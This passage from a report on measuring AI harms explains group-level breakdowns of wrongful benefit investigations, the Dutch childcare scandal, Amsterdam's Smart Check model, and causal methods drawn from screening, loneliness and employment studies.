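To detect a change, the team has to repeat the survey with the same wording, the same definition of eligibility and the same check. The survey should be run by a body that neither sells the chatbot nor pays the benefit, such as a national statistics office. With 5,000 interviews and about 45 cases, chance alone could move the count by a dozen or so from one year to the next, so only a large change would stand out. Most of the people interviewed won't know which version of a chatbot they used, so the team will usually have to rely on the month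 in which they used it.

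## Breaking results down by group

The benefits office's rate of 8.4% is an average over 95,000 people with valid claims, so one group could fare much worse than that. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the claimants belong to two groups.

| | Valid claims | Wrongly investigated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 76,000 | 5,700 | 7.5% |
| Group B | 19,000 | 2,300 | 12.1% |
| Everyone | 95,000 | 8,000 | 8.4% |

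A valid claimant in group B is 1.6 times as likely to be wrongly investigated as one in group A. At group A's rate, the office would have wrongly investigated 1,425 people in group B instead of 2,300. The citywide rate stays close to group A's because four in five claimants belong to group A. Very small groups affect the citywide rate even less. The office could wrongly investigate every member of a group of 300 people, and the citywide rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

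OHCHR therefore wants indicators that monitors can break down by the grounds on which human rights law prohibits discrimination, such as sex, age, ethnicity, religion and disability. But it recognises no blanket duty to do so for ethnicity, where national authorities decide based on the need for the data and how sensitive the question is. The UN disability convention is firmer and requires states to collect data and break them down "as appropriate".

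How the office expresses the gap also matters. The ratio of 1.6 compares the shares of valid claimants in each group whom the office harmed. Comparing the shares it left alone, 92.5% and 87.9%, gives a ratio of 0.95, which would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule that US regulators apply to hiring. Both ratios are correct, but when a harm is fairly rare, the second kind will nearly always look reassuring, so the office should publish the two rates themselves.

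### Rules for collecting group data

Filling in the table requires knowing who belongs to group B. OHCHR sets three principles for collecting this information. Under self-identification, people state their own group, and for ethnicity they may name several or none. A working document from OHCHR (2018) allows exceptions to this only where they are justified. Participation means that the groups help to define the data and understand how others could use that data, though who makes the final decision on the categories is a separate dispute. Data protection means that the law controls who may hold the information and for what purpose, and that people can see and correct their own records.

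These principles are easier to apply to a census than to a company's logs. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2025) notes that expectations about self-identification and disaggregation cannot apply uniformly to all data holders, because businesses generate much of their data incidentally. For example, a chatbot company that guesses its users' sex from their writing is not relying on self-identification.

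Governments' past misuse of population data is one reason for strict data protection. OHCHR's guide summarises research on this by Seltzer and Anderson. During the Second World War, several European countries abused their population registers to help the Nazis persecute Jews, Roma and others, and 73% of the Jewish population of the Netherlands died. In Rwanda, the Belgian colonial administration added the categories Hutu and Tutsi to the registration system in the 1930s. Sixty years later, the organisers of the 1994 genocide used those categories to plan the killing. A promise of confidentiality from the government that collects the data therefore offers limited protection, because the register may outlast that government.

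Seltzer and Anderson recommend several safeguards, including legal guarantees of confidentiality and the removal of identifying details. They also suggest keeping, in another country, the file that links records to people, so that local courts cannot reach it. Their most useful suggestion for the benefits office is to prefer sample surveys to full counts. A survey of 5,000 valid claimants, 1,000 of them from group B, should find rates of roughly 12.1% for group B, give or take 2 points, and 7.5% for the others, give or take 0.8. That would show the gap clearly without anyone recording the ethnicity of the other 90,000 people. The estimate assumes that the people the office investigated are as willing to answer as everyone else.

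### When a group is small

Suppose the office also measures a third group, with only 300 valid claimants, and finds that it wrongly investigated 30 of them. The rate is 10%, but the 95% range is about 6.6% to 13.4%. Group A's 7.5% and group B's 12.1% both fall inside that range, so the office can't tell which of the two the third group resembles.

If those 300 are all the group's claimants, 10% is the exact rate for that year. The range matters when judging whether the group faces a higher risk that will probably continue or just had a bad year.

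Pooling several years of data would narrow the range. With 150 cases among 1,500 people over five years, it would run from 8.5% to 11.5%, which excludes both 7.5% and 12.1%. However, five years of data would probably mix several versions of the model. Comparing many groups also makes it likely that some will look unusual by chance. Even if the office treated 20 groups identically, at least one would fall outside its 95% range about 64% of the time. A single odd result is therefore a reason to check the case files, but perhaps not to do anything more.

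### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best evidence of what a breakdown by group can reveal, and how late it can come, is from the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance, and for years it pursued suspected fraud so harshly that some families had to repay large sums over small mistakes. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in 2021.

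From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose childcare allowance applications for manual checks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model took Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants without it. Anyone with access to the list of inputs could have spotted the use of citizenship. Its effect on people was harder to see. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published the first full measurement in a preliminary study, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), which covered everyone who received the allowance in 2014, some 528,000 people, and everyone who received it in 2018.

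| Share of recipients selected in 2014 | Dutch descent | Foreign descent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "calculator", the most common check | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.6 |
| Risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8 |
| Rule for high allowances and high risk | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.5 |
| CAF fraud investigations | 0.07% | 1.05% | 15 |
| Any of these | 11.03% | 21.38% | 1.9 |

Monitoring by group would have had to cover each kind of check separately. The overall ratio of 1.9 is already bad, but it mostly reflects the calculator and hides how much more unequal the risk model and the fraud investigations were.

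The authority already held the data needed for this table, including each person's nationality and the date they received a citizen number. Yet in 2022 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the benefits office had no information on ethnicity or origin, although second nationalities had been visible in one of its systems. It also said that nobody had analysed why some backgrounds were more common among the victims. Statistics Netherlands had by then found that almost half of the recognised victims were born abroad. Comparing the rates for people born abroad and in the Netherlands would also require the share of all recipients who were born abroad.

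The institute, as an outside body, also needed access to the data. It waited about five months for the first set and about as long for the second, according to its English account on the website of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. Its findings on 2014 appeared in September 2022.

Even this table doesn't contain the outcome indicator proposed for the benefits office, because it counts everyone selected for a check, whether or not they had done anything wrong. The closest figures are for a label of "intent or gross negligence", which barred parents from a repayment plan they could afford. In 2014 the authority gave it to 3.25% of recipients of foreign descent and 0.48% of those of Dutch descent. A later sample suggested that about 94% of such labels were unjustified. If that share was the same for both groups, the authority wrongly labelled about 3.1% of recipients of foreign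 descent and 0.45% of those of Dutch descent.

The figures had legal consequences. Under EU and Dutch equality law, a large enough statistical gap creates a presumption of indirect discrimination, and the authority must then prove in each case that it did not discriminate. The claimant doesn't have to show intent or explain the gap.

The courts give little guidance on how large a difference between groups must be to count as significant, so the institute set its own threshold using the odds ratio, which compares the number of people selected for each one not selected in the two groups. It used the ratio to calculate how 100 selected people would divide between the groups if both were the same size. The high-allowance rule had an odds ratio of 3.52 in 2018, which gives 78 people of foreign descent and 22 of Dutch descent. The institute treated a shift of more than 25 points from an even split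 as significant.

The invented benefits office has an odds ratio of 1.7, which gives 63 and 37, a shift of 13 points. By this standard the gap is too small on its own. But EU case law also accepts a smaller gap that persists over a long period, and the institute relied on that for the calculator, whose odds ratio in 2014 was about the same. People in group B would therefore need several years of figures to challenge the office, which is a good argument for publishing the breakdown every year.

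### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, because it wanted to avoid a repeat of the scandal. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier claims, and left out sex, age and nationality. The city tested it for bias, corrected it, retested it and stopped it after a live pilot. The figures below come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

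| Who or what chose the applications | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in a test without consequences | Men (by 14%) and people without Dutch citizenship (by 30%) |
| Corrected model, in the same kind of test | Gap by nationality almost gone |
| Corrected model, in live use in 2023 | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

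The city made the correction by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. Among the rest, it did the reverse. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

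The benefits office's process indicator for non-discrimination is the share of model versions that the developer tests for group differences before release. Smart Check would have scored 100% on this indicator, and its bias in live use would still have been unexpected.

Nobody has a full explanation for the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off for flagging people was too low, because more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction.

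Some of the gap may be chance, since only about 1,600 applications went through the pilot. Suppose, for illustration, that half came from women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%, a gap of 3.3 points with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The city could not have ruled out either no real difference or a gap twice as large, so stopping was defensible.

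According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city went back to a process it had earlier tested and found to be biased, without knowing whether the model was any worse.

Smart Check also shows how much depends on the measure of fairness. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model:

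| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. These percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. When groups differ like this and a model makes mistakes, equalising one measure generally widens the gap on another. Earlier investigators assigned the labels and may have judged the groups differently, so the 60% and 47% could already contain some bias.

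The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The benefits office's 8.4% is the fourth measure, which seems better for people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 500 valid applications in the first and 900 in the second, and the city wrongly investigates 90 people in each. The third measure is 9% for both groups, but the fourth, an honest applicant's risk of being investigated, is 18% in the first group and 10% in the second.

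Equalising any measure for one characteristic can leave disparities in others. The reweighting made the model less fair to full-time parents, and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that it could still discriminate against, for example, migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. As he said, this is hard to detect. Splitting 1,600 applications by sex, migration background, parenthood and five districts gives 40 groups of 40 people on average, far too few to measure such discrimination.

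### The conflict over sensitive data

Those who want offices to hold group data can cite Smart Check. Its model left out sex and nationality but was still biased by both, and only a test using those data could reveal the bias. Offices that never run such a test lack this evidence. Rotterdam, for example, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

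The childcare scandal gives reasons both for and against restricting the data. The tax authority illegally registered people's second nationalities. It used nationality in its fraud investigations and kept a blacklist of almost 250,000 people, on which people of foreign descent were heavily over-represented. But the institute needed nationality records to establish the presumption of discrimination.

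Much of the conflict between restricting sensitive data and using it to test for bias goes away if different people check a system for bias and use it to select claimants. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) demands a ban on nationality and ethnicity data in risk scoring for fraud and crime. Such a ban is compatible with a statistics office holding the data to test the scores, but much less so with a benefits office storing ethnicity in the same file that its investigators open.

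EU data protection law puts ethnicity, religion and health into "special categories" that organisations may use only under listed exceptions. Sex, age and nationality are outside those categories, so the benefits office could compare men and women fairly easily but would need a specific legal basis to compare ethnic groups. Article 4a of the amended AI Act has provided one since July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the developer of a high-risk system may process special-category data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The developer must limit reuse, secure the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

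The European Commission had proposed opening this route to developers and deployers of all AI systems. The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim, according to Mondaq, but insisted that the change must not weaken the right to data protection. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) lists those covered by the final text as developers of high-risk systems, and both developers and deployers of other systems. The list does not include deployers of high-risk systems, so the exception may not cover a benefits office that uses one. The office may have to ask the software company to run the test, or rely on a national law that permits official statistics.

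The duty to delete is also hard to reconcile with monitoring, which has to continue after a correction, as Smart Check showed. A reasonable solution is to delete the individual records after each round and keep only the counts for each group.

An organisation that can't collect sensitive data may infer group membership from other data. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens had no data on ethnicity, so it counted people as being of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, alone or alongside a Dutch one, or had come to the Netherlands after 1989. This definition includes a Dutch citizen born abroad who moved to the Netherlands in 1995, but not someone born in Rotterdam to Surinamese parents who has only a Dutch passport. The institute chose it to capture people whom officials might recognise as foreign, for instance from their names. Self-identification could miss some of them,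 since a person who identifies simply as Dutch can still attract suspicion.

Random errors in a proxy usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the benefits office infers group membership from surnames, and misclassifies 20% of group B as group A and 5% of group A as group B. The group sizes still look right, but the rates become 7.7% and 11.2%, and the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4.

Errors that are related to the harm can exaggerate the gap instead. Suppose the office uses postcodes to guess claimants' groups, with the same error rates, and the model also relies on postcodes. The 3,800 people from group A who live in the "wrong" postcodes might then face a rate of 15%. The office would count them in group B, and the ratio would come out at 1.7. To measure the proxy's errors, the office could ask a random sample of claimants for their group, preferably through a statistics office, and compare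 the answers with its guesses. It would need to make this comparison separately for claimants it investigated and those it did not, because a proxy distorts the gap much less if it is equally accurate for both.

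## Finding out how much of a change the AI caused

Even an accurate rate for every group would not show how much of the harm the model caused. The invented benefits office wrongly investigated people before it bought the software, and would presumably have continued to do so without the software.

For many human rights purposes, it doesn't matter how much of a change the AI caused. OHCHR's *Report on Indicators for Monitoring Compliance with International Human Rights Instruments* (2008) gives priority to the duty bearer's efforts, alongside its commitments and results, while the United Nations guide of 2012 gives priority to whether people enjoy their rights. Neither aim requires an estimate of how many violations a particular policy caused. A state that detains people arbitrarily has to stop, whether the reason is a bad law, poorly trained police or a faulty database. Likewise, the city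 is responsible for all 8,000 wrong investigations.

The OHCHR guide points out that the number of arbitrary detentions shows the scale of the problem but not its causes, so monitors need other indicators for those. OHCHR also wants each process indicator to link a state's action to a milestone it should help to reach. But monitors can assume that link when they choose the indicators, without measuring it.

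The claim that a model caused 8,000 wrong investigations is false if most of those people would have been investigated anyway. The number it did cause has to be worked out before the city decides whether to switch the model off, before a court divides the costs between the city and the software company, and before a regulator lets other cities buy the same product. The Joint Committee on Human Rights lists the difficulty of identifying the cause of a harm among the problems with existing protections, and notes that it is hard to tell why an opaque system produced a result. Opacity is a serious obstacle for a claimant who wants to know why the model chose her, but it is much less of an obstacle to finding the model's average effect, which only requires comparing what happens with the model and without it.

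The "without" half of the comparison, called the counterfactual, is what would have happened to the same people if the office had not used the model. Nobody can observe it because the office handles each claim only once, so researchers have to find a stand-in, and some stand-ins are much better than others.

### Four stand-ins for the office without the model

The best method is a randomised trial. The office could send each new claim at random to one of two queues. In one, staff use the model's scores to choose whom to investigate, and in the other they choose as they did before. Because the assignment is random, both queues should contain a similar mix of claims, even in characteristics nobody thought to record. Any difference in outcomes between them that is too large to be chance is then due to the model or to how staff use it. Staff who work on both queues may learn from the model what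 a suspicious claim looks like and apply this to the other queue, which would shrink the difference.

A staggered rollout is nearly as good as a trial if the order is random. Suppose the office has ten district teams and gives the model to one more team each month. The teams still waiting show what happens without it. If the manager starts with the best-run teams instead of choosing at random, the early results will make the model look better than it is. Managers may find a staggered rollout easier to accept than a trial because every team eventually gets the model. However, the comparison group shrinks every month and is gone once the tenth team has the model, so this method can't measure an effect that takes a year to emerge.

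Often the whole city already uses the model, so the researcher has to look for a similar city without it. In this invented example, both cities wrongly investigated 6.0% of valid claimants in the year before the first city bought the model.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with the model | 6.0% | 8.4% | +2.4 points |
| Similar city without it | 6.0% | 7.0% | +1.0 point |
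| Difference | | | 1.4 points |

The rate also rose by one percentage point in a city that had no model, perhaps because of a national campaign against fraud. If the first city's rate would have risen by the same amount without the model, the model accounts for the other 1.4 points. Among 95,000 valid claimants, that is about 1,330 people, or one in six of the 8,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

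The weakest design compares the city only with its own past. It would attribute the full 2.4 points, or 2,280 people, to the model, which is 950 too many if the second city is a good guide. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which people who used a companion chatbot grew less lonely. A before-and-after study would have attributed the whole improvement to the chatbot, but the control group also grew less lonely, possibly because people experienced the daily check-ins as a form of care. The chatbot group was still significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days.

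All of these designs estimate a net effect. A net increase of 1,330 could mean that the model led the office to wrongly investigate 4,000 people it would otherwise have left alone, while sparing 2,670 whom staff would have wrongly investigated. These two sets of people may belong to different groups, as when Amsterdam's model shifted the burden from one nationality to another. So the comparison needs repeating for each group, even when the overall effect is close to zero.

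### Testing the comparison

The figure of 1,330 depends on the assumption that the two cities' rates would have risen by the same amount if neither had used a model. No test can prove this, because it concerns something that didn't happen, but several tests can show that a comparison is bad.

The most useful check is to look at earlier years. Suppose that in the year before the model arrived, the second city's rate held steady at 6.0% while the first city's rose from 5.6% to 6.0%. The first city's rate was already rising 0.4 points a year faster than the second's. If that trend would have continued without the model, the estimate of the model's effect falls to 1.0 point, or 950 people.

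Another test uses an outcome that the model could not have changed. If the office also handles a housing grant entirely by hand, the researcher can compare wrong investigations for that grant in the two cities. If these also rose by 1.4 points more in the first city than in the second, something else about the first city, such as a stricter head of investigations, is a more likely cause than the model.

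The researcher also has to find out what the second city was doing. If its staff had started using a chatbot to summarise claims, the researcher would be comparing two kinds of AI, and 1.4 points would be the wrong estimate of AI's effect.

If the second city has as many claimants as the first, the usual formula puts the effect at 1.4 points, give or take 0.3. That margin allows for chance in which claimants got investigated, but not for cities drifting apart for local reasons. More comparison cities help show how large that drift can be. If ten other cities without the model saw changes ranging from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2.5, a rise of 2.4 would be within that range, and the model's effect would be unclear.

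### AI in breast screening

Some of the strongest evidence on any AI system in real use comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups for mammography screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious-looking areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

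| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome, shown in the second row, was cancers that appear between screenings. These tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme should leave few of them. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial set out to check only that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it passed that test narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial is good evidence that AI did this without serious damage, but not that it prevents cancers from being missed.

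The gain in detection is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Lund University reports 82 cancers between screenings with AI and 93 without. Together with the detection rates, this implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have been found within two years, cancers between screenings should have fallen by about 76. They fell by 11, and by only about 33 even at the most favourable end of the uncertainty range. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced more than two years later or, if they were growing very slowly, perhaps never. Finding a cancer that would have surfaced later may save a life, but finding one that never would have surfaced leads to unnecessary treatment. A health service that used the detection rate as its only outcome indicator would count both as successes.

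### Chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress had no comparison group, so they could not show whether ChatGPT contributed to the distress. Several teams have run experiments on chatbots and loneliness, and the results are easier to interpret if the reader knows what each team randomised.

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned whether each person typed or talked to the chatbot, how expressive its voice was, and what kind of topic they discussed. The study had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less, but the team warns that holidays or the time of year could explain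 both changes.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, even allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to use it, and people who are becoming lonelier may well talk to a chatbot more. The comparison between voice and text may also be biased, because the main analysis adjusts for time spent, and having a voice led people to spend more time. Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can bring back the bias that randomising removed.

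In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They made the versions, which ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by altering the internal workings of an open-weight model. A separate set of 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold ones. A one-day trial would have missed the later results. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, yet users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from a month of use.

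Unlike those two experiments, the one in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withheld AI from regular users. The researchers paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, a small effect, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or family for help they would normally have sought from a chatbot.

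This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of AI makes people a little lonelier, but it has weaknesses:

- In the 14-day group, 86% of participants completed the final survey, against 74% in the one-day group. If the people who left were unusually lonely or unusually content, the comparison is skewed. The team reports that reweighting the results for dropout made little difference.
- About 19% of those who finished in the 14-day group broke the rules at some point. This probably makes the measured effect too small.
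- Participants knew which group they were in, and loneliness was self-reported.
- Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample leaves out people who would refuse, who may be the most attached to it.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the benefit was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but unrelated to how many minutes a day they used AI. So the experiment does not support the simplest interpretation of the correlation Fang and colleagues found, that each extra hour of use does more damage.

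Zhao and colleagues' finding is also compatible with the companion-chatbot experiment, in which talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness. That experiment measured how people felt soon after a conversation, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured how they felt after two weeks of organising their lives differently. A chatbot could easily comfort someone in the evening and also keep them from phoning a friend.

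Researchers can't use these designs to study loneliness over years, since few people would give up AI for that long. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) instead surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and followed up about a year later. It links sustained use for companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and use of the service was not randomly assigned. The researchers sensibly corrected for the missing 63%, but the correction relies on assumptions about why people dropped out. The findings point in roughly the same direction as those of short randomised studies, and because the two kinds of study have different faults, their agreement is more persuasive than either alone.

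### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

Nobody can randomly assign AI to an economy, so research on jobs relies on versions of the two-city comparison. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could assist with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, and the team found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

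The less exposed occupations serve as the comparison, like the second city in the benefits example. This comparison passes some of the tests. Experienced workers in the same exposed occupations show no similar gap, which counts against explanations that would affect everyone in those jobs. The result also changes little after excluding technology firms or allowing for interest rates and remote work.

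It handles earlier trends less well. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took the gap below its pre-pandemic level. A simple return to normal would have stopped in late 2022.

Education is the hardest factor to account for. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this reduces the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from about 18 points to 9. If something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt graduate employment, 9 is the better estimate. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 is better. We can't tell from the data which is right. The payroll sample may also be unusual, since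 the equivalent gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13 points there and only 2 in a large government survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and decline to present them as an estimate of AI's effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reach a seemingly opposite result for Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers from 11 highly exposed occupations in 7,000 workplaces about their chatbot use, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch.

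The two studies conflict less than the headlines suggest. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark. They question whether AI caused the fall, because it was no steeper in workplaces that had adopted chatbots.

One possible explanation is that something other than AI has affected these occupations since 2022, and a comparison between occupations would wrongly attribute its effect to AI. Another is that AI affects adopters and non-adopters alike. For example, a marketing agency that doesn't use AI might stop hiring juniors because its clients now use chatbots to write their own copy. Comparing agencies with each other would then show no difference, however many jobs had been lost.

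The Danish comparison between workplaces would also understate any effect, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them, and active encouragement roughly doubled that. Suppose that junior hiring falls by 10% in a workplace where everybody uses chatbots, and by proportionately less elsewhere. It would fall by 8% where 80% of staff use them and by 4% where 40% do, so the comparison would show a difference of only 4 percentage points, half the actual fall in the workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and since then the American gap has widened and AI tools have become much more capable.

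Studies comparing US firms that adopted AI with firms that did not have reached conflicting results. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) analysed the résumés of 62 million workers and identified adopters by their job advertisements for staff to integrate AI into the business. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) identified adopters among 21,559 firms by their spending on AI through Ramp, a payments company that employs two of the three authors.

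| Study | Comparison | Result for junior or young workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations, US | 19% below where they would be had they kept pace |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others, Denmark | No difference |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that advertise for AI integrators and others, US | Sharp fall |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Firms before and after adopting AI, by how much they spend, US | Up 12% at the biggest spenders |

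Selection could produce much of this spread. A fast-growing start-up is likely to spend heavily on AI and to hire juniors, without the spending causing the hiring. A company that advertises for an AI integrator may already be reorganising in ways that cut junior jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider comparisons of adopters promising but list the same problem, along with poor measures of adoption and firms that change their hiring in anticipation of AI.

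On this evidence, AI is a plausible cause of part of the fall in young people's employment in exposed American occupations, but nobody knows how large a part. The gap is still worth tracking, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues regularly update their figures. Governments that use the series should describe it as a gap between occupations, not as the number of jobs AI has destroyed.

### Rare harms need enormous trials

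A trial has to be large enough for the effect to stand out from chance. The standard formula for the number of people in each group, with an 80% probability of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm, is:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harm without the AI system and p₂ is the rate with it. Rare harms need such large samples because the denominator squares the difference between these rates, which is already tiny.

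| Harm | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong investigation (invented) | 7.0% | 8.4% | 5,700 |
| Cancer between screenings (Swedish trial) | 1.76 per 1,000 | 1.55 per 1,000 | 590,000 |
| A rare harm (invented) | 10 per 100,000 | 12 per 100,000 | 4.3 million |

The first and last rows both describe a 20% rise. The benefits office could detect its rise with about six weeks of claims. For the rare harm, 4.3 million people in each group would produce about 430 cases without AI and 520 with it. Chance alone typically moves the difference between these counts by about 30, so a gap of nearly 90 is only just convincing. The Swedish trial had about 53,000 women in each group, an eleventh of what it would have needed to confirm a 12% fall.

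A company with over a billion users could fill both groups of the largest trial with less than 1% of them. But it can randomise only what it controls, such as which version of a chatbot people get, and the harm may appear only in records held by others. To measure suicides, for example, the company would need to link its users to death registers, which raises the same privacy objections as linking chatbot logs to benefit records.

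Very widely used products also have few non-users to compare with users. Zhao and colleagues argue that trials which introduce people to AI will get harder as the number of non-users shrinks, and they see experiments that take AI away as a complement. The remaining non-users are a poor comparison group because they are likely to be unusual, for instance older or deliberately avoiding the technology. They are also partly exposed, since they read AI-written text and compete for jobs with people who use AI. Paying 300 people to stop using AI for two weeks doesn't remove this indirect exposure, so it measures how AI affects an individual user in a society where AI is already widespread.

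### Models that change before the results arrive

Outcome indicators take a long time to show results, and AI suppliers release new versions in the meantime. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result came out in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial product. Version 2.1 had been available for clinical use since December 2024, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions had already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

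In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a model on the same 117,709 old mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Of the 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, version 2.1 gave its top score to 89 and version 1.7 to 90, but these were partly different cancers. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 23 that version 1.7 had scored lower, and gave lower scores to 24 that version 1.7 had put in the top category. Version 2.1 also gave its top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled for what turned out to be false alarms, compared with 25.2% for version 1.7.

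The newer version is probably at least as good overall. Still, a woman's result could depend on which version her clinic had installed, and the old trial did not test the new software. Larsen and colleagues also could not measure how radiologists would react to the new scores, because the radiologists in their data had worked without AI. The study does show that a new version is easy to compare with its predecessor when somebody has kept the old software and the old cases.

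### What regulators could require

Most of the difficulties above are easier to prevent before a system goes live than to fix afterwards. A regulator, or a city writing a contract, could ask for four things in advance.

The first is a baseline. An organisation should record its outcome indicator for at least a year before it switches a system on, using the same definition it will use afterwards. Both the before-and-after comparison and the comparison with the second city need the 6.0% figure from the year before the model was introduced.

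When a rollout has to happen in stages anyway, the order should be random. Software companies often release an update to a small share of users first to catch faults. If a company chooses those users at random and records who they were, the release also serves as a trial at almost no extra cost.

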